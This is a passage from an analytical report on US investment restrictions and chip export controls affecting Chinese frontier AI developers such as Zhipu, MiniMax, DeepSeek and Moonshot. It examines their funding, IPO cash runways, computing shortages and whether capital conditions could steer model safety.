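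Whether such restrictions are worthwhile depends on how much harm one assumes the leaked knowledge does. In one model described in the chapter, raising barriers to foreign corporate investors could be optimal if the security cost equals 2.3 percent of American GDP, a figure based on past spending on nuclear deterrence. If the cost is more modest, lowering the barriers is optimal in the same model. Nobody can observe the true cost, so the model cannot show whether barriers should be raised or lowered.

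### Chinese start-ups without American backers

No study seems to have followed Chinese AI start-ups after their American investors left and measured what happened to their funding, patents or survival. The FIRRMA results suggest that losing a few investors can drive away others, which could also happen in China because American funds there invested alongside local ones. But Chinese government funds behave differently from private investors. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) is a difference-in-differences study of Chinese venture deals during the trade war with the United States. It found that independent funds invested less in the industries most exposed to the trade war, partly because they saw less chance of a successful exit, while government funds did not pull back.

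Government money may be spent less well, however. Luong (2024) described corruption, waste and poor coordination in state guidance funds in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, and cited a Chinese research firm's finding that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. A start-up might survive on such money but be worse run.

The closest evidence on how American pressure affects whole companies is about export controls. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared companies on the Entity List with other Chinese companies between 2012 and 2024. Being put on the list reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on measures that help predict whether a company survives. Other researchers they cite found that companies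 on the list did more research and filed more patents.

These effects come mainly from losing American technology, so they provide little evidence about the effects of losing American investors. The data also cannot show whether a listed company moved its business into a new affiliate, which would make the company shrink on paper while its owners carried on as before. Zhipu raised billions by selling shares after its own listing, which shows how far an AI developer can depart from the average.

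Restrictions on American investors also limit what Americans learn from foreign start-ups. Qiu's *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* found that after a foreign start-up's first deal with an American venture firm, Americans became 18 percent more likely to cite the patents the start-up already held. Citations from other countries did not change. The effect was concentrated among American start-ups connected to the investing firm through earlier joint deals. Patents are a poor measure of what happens in AI, where Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. Because those models are public, Americans probably lose less knowledge in AI than in biotech.

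### Other reasons investors left

Foreign investors became cautious about Chinese technology around 2020, when Beijing began to tighten control over the sector, according to KrASIA. The tutoring ban and the action against Didi in July 2021 then caused heavy losses for foreign shareholders. Even without a Treasury rule, these losses gave American fund managers reason to think that another Chinese app company might be next.

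Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reports that investment by yuan funds had fallen along with foreign investment. The American rules cannot directly explain the fall in Chinese investment. The number of new companies recorded by the data firm IT Juzi fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). That drop is too large to take literally, and IT Juzi's chief executive said the data did not cover all start-ups. But a weak economy and fewer chances to sell shares clearly hurt investors of every nationality.

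Interest rates also rose sharply in the United States from 2022. A venture fund waits years for its return, so higher rates make that return worth less today. At 1 percent interest, $100 million in eight years is worth about $92 million now, but at 5 percent it is worth only $68 million. Kalyanpur and his co-authors had argued that near-zero rates helped investors overlook political risk in China. If so, higher rates should have made them less willing to do so. But rates affect start-ups everywhere, and China's share of the world's venture capital fell from 31 percent in 2016 to 6 percent in early 2025, according to China Innovation Watch, so most of that decline must have causes specific to China.

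American policy may have discouraged investment in China even before the rule took effect in January 2025. Members of Congress criticised American venture investments there, and KrASIA reports that this forced some firms to spin off their Chinese businesses. Sequoia announced its split in June 2023, two months before Biden's order. Comparing investment before and after January 2025 would therefore miss the effect of American pressure on investors who left earlier because they expected a ban.

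Most likely, Beijing's crackdown and poor returns started the retreat, and American pressure then kept American investors from coming back. The best evidence for the effect of American pressure comes from after January 2025, when DeepSeek's success revived interest in Chinese AI. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund and other Asian investors bought into MiniMax at its IPO, while the Treasury investigated the best-known American venture deal, Benchmark's investment in Manus. Without the rule, more American firms would probably have invested.

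A proper test would compare American funds with European or Gulf funds in the same Chinese AI deals, before and after the Treasury's rule. All of them faced the same Chinese economy and excitement about DeepSeek, but the rule applied only to the American funds. The test would still have to allow for Gulf funds that avoid China to please Washington.

The effect of the Treasury's proposed flat ban will be harder to measure, because Beijing has reportedly told several leading AI developers to refuse American money. If American investment in them falls to zero in 2027, the data will not show which government stopped it.

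## Whether less foreign money slows frontier AI

Losing foreign investors slows a developer only if a lack of money was limiting its progress. Developers also need advanced chips, engineers who can train very large models, and good training data, and extra money helps less when any of these is scarce. In 2026, the best-known Chinese developers seem to have had more trouble getting computing power and stronger models' answers to train on than finding investors.

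### What the leading developers spend

American developers have far more to spend than Chinese ones. By Mowshowitz's count from its IPO filing, Anthropic still held about $131 billion in October 2026 and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February that it planned $175 billion to $185 billion in capital spending for the year. Alibaba plans to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

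The independent Chinese developers spend far less than Anthropic. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $315 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). MiniMax spent $297 million, mainly on computing for training, according to TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术*. Even if Anthropic's computing commitments were spread over ten years, one year's share would be about 65 times the two Chinese companies' combined annual research spending at that pace. The comparison is rough, since part of Anthropic's computing serves customers and the Chinese research budgets include salaries.

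The gap in results is much smaller than the gap in funding. MiniMax's M3, released in June 2026, came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Companies that spend similar amounts can also produce models of different quality. Zhipu and MiniMax each lost about $290 million in the first half, excluding accounting items such as staff shares, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 ranked above M3 on a broad index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. This may be partly because MiniMax also makes video models. *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (刘, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said text models receive about four times the training resources of video models. Yan also thinks that choosing the right technical path matters more in the long run than the size of a company's computing cluster. As the founder of a smaller company, he has an interest in this view,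 but the ranking is some evidence for it.

Zhipu buys hardly any equipment and instead pays other companies for computing services. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was 74.7 million yuan, 84 percent less than the year before, while its research spending was 3.18 billion yuan, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's legal name. Zhipu can therefore turn new money into computing power quickly, provided that a supplier has chips to rent and may lawfully rent them to a Chinese company.

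### How many months of work a listing buys

A simple sum gives an idea of what a government takes away when it refuses a listing:

months of work = 12 × money raised ÷ yearly loss

Zhipu's IPO raised about HK$4.9 billion ($630 million) after costs, enough to cover about 13 months of losses at the rate of the first half of 2026. Its adjusted loss for that half was 1.96 billion yuan, or about $580 million a year at that rate. The adjusted loss is a better guide than the reported loss, which includes changes in the book value of preferred shares that use up no cash. The IPO total is more than the HK$4.3 billion raised on listing day, probably because the banks later sold the extra 15 percent of shares that Hong Kong offerings usually allow.

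| Sale in 2026 | Money raised | Yearly loss at first-half pace | Months covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, January IPO | $630 million | $580 million | 13 |
| Zhipu, July share sale | $4,030 million | $580 million | 83 |
| MiniMax, January IPO | $710 million | $590 million | 14 |
| MiniMax, July shares and bonds | $2,050 million | $590 million | 42 |

These figures are too generous because the companies keep spending more. Citi, an American bank, expects MiniMax's adjusted loss for 2026 to reach about $710 million, so the IPO would pay for 12 months rather than 14. Zhipu spent its proceeds faster. It had planned to put about 70 percent of them into research on general-purpose models between 2026 and 2028, according to Caixin Global (2025). By the end of June, less than six months after listing, it had used more than 93 percent of all the proceeds, or about $590 million. Its operating costs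 for the half year were roughly $460 million, so some of the money must have gone on things that do not yet count as costs, such as computing paid for in advance.

At that point Zhipu had 3.99 billion yuan (about $590 million) in cash. Without the IPO, it would have run out by the summer unless it had spent less, found other investors or held savings that the accounts list separately. So Beijing had real power over Zhipu at the end of 2025, when the company needed clearance to sell shares. That power was brief, because after the July sale Zhipu could have kept spending at the same pace for years.

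MiniMax is in a similar position, with more than $3 billion in cash. TMTPost's article estimates that this would last three to five years and argues that the quality of its models, no longer its cash, limits the company.

### Which developers depend on outside investors

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent pay for their models mostly out of profits from shopping, advertising and games, so a ban on foreign investment in their AI work should hardly affect them. American pressure on Alibaba has not visibly interrupted its releases. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, two months after the Pentagon added the company to the 1260H list. Tencent also has enough money to fund other developers, and was considering investing about 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek.

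DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026 and was funded by High-Flyer, the hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). It released V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, before then, so a funding ban could not have stopped them. Liang said in a 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the American ban on advanced chips was.

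DeepSeek's June 2026 round complicates that picture, because outsiders supplied about 30 billion of the 50 billion yuan. The company's costs had probably outgrown what Liang wanted to pay alone, though a company may also raise money to set a price for the shares it gives its staff. Liang still kept control. At a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion, the outsiders' money bought only about 8 percent of the company, and the named investors have no votes. Those investors are Chinese, so an American ban would not have affected the round.

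Model releases from Zhipu and Moonshot AI do not show a slowdown from restrictions on foreign funding. Like MiniMax and StepFun, they have no hedge fund or shopping business behind them, so one would expect a funding ban to hit these four companies hardest. Zhipu moved from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5 after it joined the Entity List in January 2025, launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and followed it with GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in July 2026, about three months after officials had reportedly told it to refuse American money. MiniMax's shares fell by about a quarter in the two trading days around K3's launch.

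The prediction fails because these developers found other investors in Hong Kong and among Chinese companies and state funds. But releases are an imperfect test of progress. A new version can be only a small improvement, and nobody can observe how much better Kimi K3 would have been with another billion dollars. The test also leaves out start-ups that closed or never launched because they could not find a first investor.

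### Money that cannot find chips

Zhipu told shareholders that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February 2026, and that customers kept coming even though it had raised the price of calls to its models by 83 percent since the end of 2025. MiniMax also raised prices while capacity was short, according to Caixin Global (2026). A company whose customers will pay that much more would normally rent more chips, so the chips were probably hard to get. A lack of cash might explain Zhipu's shortage in February, but not after July, when it raised $4 billion.

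A developer cannot use more computing than the scarcer of money and chips allows:

usable computing = the smaller of (budget ÷ rental price) and (what suppliers can lawfully provide)

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer with dollars could avoid the chip limit by renting Nvidia chips in another country. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

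Foreign money was better than yuan for buying computing abroad, because yuan are subject to exchange controls when they leave China. A Cayman company could send the dollars it had raised in Hong Kong straight to a data centre in Malaysia. The best argument that foreign capital mattered to frontier AI is that it bought computing that American export controls kept out of China. Beijing's pressure on developers to move their parent companies home may therefore make it harder for them to pay for chips abroad.

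Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department has required an export licence to supply American chips to any data centre outside the United States that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200. At 35 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about 440 days to perform 10^25 operations, the level above which Part 850 bans American investment. A developer could rent smaller amounts in several places, but training one model across distant data centres is difficult.

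Zhipu's July share sale shows how far apart the limits on money and chips now are. In late November, renting one B300, an even newer Nvidia chip, cost $7.19 an hour on the Liquid Compute index, or about $63,000 a year. At that price, the $4 billion from the sale would rent roughly 64,000 of them for a year, but without a licence the limit at any one site is a few hundred comparable chips. Rental prices had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, and Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, so the licensing rule may already have been having an effect.

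Chinese developers can still spend the money they raise on Chinese chips. Zhipu's managers said the company was running its models for customers cheaply on about 100,000 domestic chips, and MiniMax expected a large domestic cluster to start operating soon. If a developer serves its customers on Chinese chips, it can save its Nvidia chips for training. How much this helps depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make, which a foreign investor in Zhipu cannot change.

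### The delays of November 2026

The best evidence so far that American pressure has slowed frontier work comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Zhipu had not released its next flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November as planned. It hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all overseas computing would lengthen the gap between its major models from the usual six months to twelve or more, putting the release of Kimi K4 in about the middle of 2027.

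Reuters tied the delays to the chip rule and to a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, and one source said this partly explained GLM-5.5's delay. Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

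GLM-5.5 was still in training when the chip rule took effect on 19 November, so it must already have been behind schedule. A shortage of good training data, in the form of answers from other companies' models, therefore seems to be one cause of Zhipu's delay so far, while the chip rule mainly threatens further delay. Moonshot's twelve-month figure is a worst-case forecast, and the company may still find chips elsewhere.

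None of the reported causes was a shortage of money. Zhipu had sold shares worth HK$31.4 billion in July and announced another big sale in September, and Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan in cash in June.

There is reason to be cautious about the story, because a late company may prefer to blame Washington, and delays are unsurprising with a model four times the size of the last one. Zhipu also released GLM-5.4 in the same week. It built that model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If that is true, a shortage of computing power may push developers towards better methods, as KrASIA suggests happened at DeepSeek.

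### Whether capital can steer development

A government could in principle use a developer's need for money to make its models safer, but no government or stock exchange seems to have made a listing or an investment conditional on safety tests or a limit to training. Existing conditions serve other purposes. CFIUS keeps foreign shareholders away from source code, the CSRC asks why a company needs a Cayman parent, and Chinese city governments want local offices. Shanghai's STAR Market comes closest to a condition on the models themselves, since developers must report how theirs ranked in leading evaluations, but a high rank indicates ability rather than safety.

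Part 850 creates an unintended incentive to limit training. An unlisted Chinese chatbot developer can take American venture money only if it trains its models with no more than 10^25 operations, so a founder who badly wants American investors has a reason to train smaller models. No developer is known to have done so, and few would when other investors are available. The Treasury's proposed flat ban would remove this incentive, because Americans could not invest however small the models were.

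The closest American case to a safety condition came through charity law. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a company with ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its promised investment if the change did not happen by the end of the year. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because a non-profit controlled OpenAI. In October they let the change go ahead in return for commitments, including that the non-profit's safety committee could stop a model's release. They set no test for OpenAI to pass and no limit on training, but they could obtain these commitments because OpenAI needed their agreement before the deadline to avoid losing investment.

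A stock exchange would find this harder to copy. Suppose Hong Kong had required developers to show, before listing, that their models would not help people make biological weapons. Zhipu would probably have complied, since it was a few months from running out of cash. The rule would not have affected Alibaba, which had already listed, or DeepSeek, which did not want to. Zhipu could also have passed the test with the model it had, then used the money it raised in July to train a more dangerous one.

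Attaching a condition to every later share sale would give regulators more influence, as long as the company kept needing money. Zhipu may need more soon because its convertible bonds fall due in September 2027. American officials have less room to impose such conditions. The SEC regulates disclosure, so it could at most ask a developer to publish its safety tests, and a government that has banned an investment can't offer continued access to that money in return for good behaviour.

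### What developers reveal when they list

Much of what outsiders know about the costs of Chinese frontier models comes from stock market listings. Zhipu's prospectus showed that its research spending rose 26-fold in two years, from 84.4 million yuan in 2022 to 528.9 million in 2023 and 2.2 billion in 2024, according to gmt8press' *Wisdom Map submits application* (2025). Researchers made up 74 percent of its staff. Its later half-year accounts showed how quickly it spent the IPO money and that its profit margin on model calls had risen from slightly below zero to 24.6 percent.

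MiniMax's documents also show that it raised the three-year ceiling on its computing purchases from Alibaba Cloud from $375 million to $1.2 billion. In the first half of 2026, it used almost two-thirds of the original limit for the year. Disney, Universal and Warner have also sued over its video models and could claim up to $75 million.

DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot work out how many months its 50 billion yuan will last. Moonshot's expected delays became public only through unnamed sources. State investors may well get detailed information from the companies they fund, but they have no duty to share it with foreigners. Pushing Chinese developers away from foreign exchanges would therefore leave American officials with less information about these companies' finances. They would lose less if the companies listed in Shanghai, where they must also publish accounts.

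Even a listed developer that publishes full accounts does not have to disclose what matters most for safety, such as how much computation it used to train each model or which dangerous abilities its testers found. Investors can learn fairly well from a listing how long the developer can keep going, but they learn much less about what it is building.

### The case for and against wider bans

Supporters of a wider American ban can point to Zhipu's place in stock indexes. MSCI added the company to its China index on 31 August 2026, and also to its emerging-markets index. American funds that copy those indexes would normally buy the shares, although American venture firms are not allowed to invest in the company privately. Zhipu receives no money directly from these purchases, but they support the price at which it sells new shares, and a higher price raises more money from the same number of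 shares. The Treasury's proposal would still allow these purchases, but it would ban a $5,000 stake in a classmate's start-up.

Money could also become a tighter limit than chips again. If Chinese factories made many more advanced chips, or Washington granted licences freely, developers would need billions more to use them, and losing foreign investors would start to hurt. An investment ban would then act as a second barrier behind the chip rule. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on Chinese investors running short of money, which has not happened yet.

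Chinese investors are the obvious replacements for American funds, and they already dominated investment in Chinese AI companies before any ban on American investment. CSET found that among deals in those companies between 2015 and 2021 with no American participant, Chinese investors alone accounted for at least 71 percent of the value and 92 percent of the number. According to KrASIA's article, Americans who stop investing also lose opportunities to learn from technology developed in China.

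A ban on traded shares would probably raise Zhipu's and MiniMax's cost of capital more than a ban on private stakes, because both now raise money on the exchange. It would also force index funds to sell, which the Treasury has tried to avoid. Neither ban would constrain Alibaba or ByteDance as much as the limit on overseas chips.

Before the American rule (Part 850) existed, CSET advised officials to first decide what an investment review should achieve and run a pilot programme to collect data. It also favoured some tougher measures, including a way to stop investment in companies on the Entity List. The rule partly followed this advice by requiring investors to report deals below its threshold for a ban. A flat ban on AI investment would mostly end that reporting after little more than two years.
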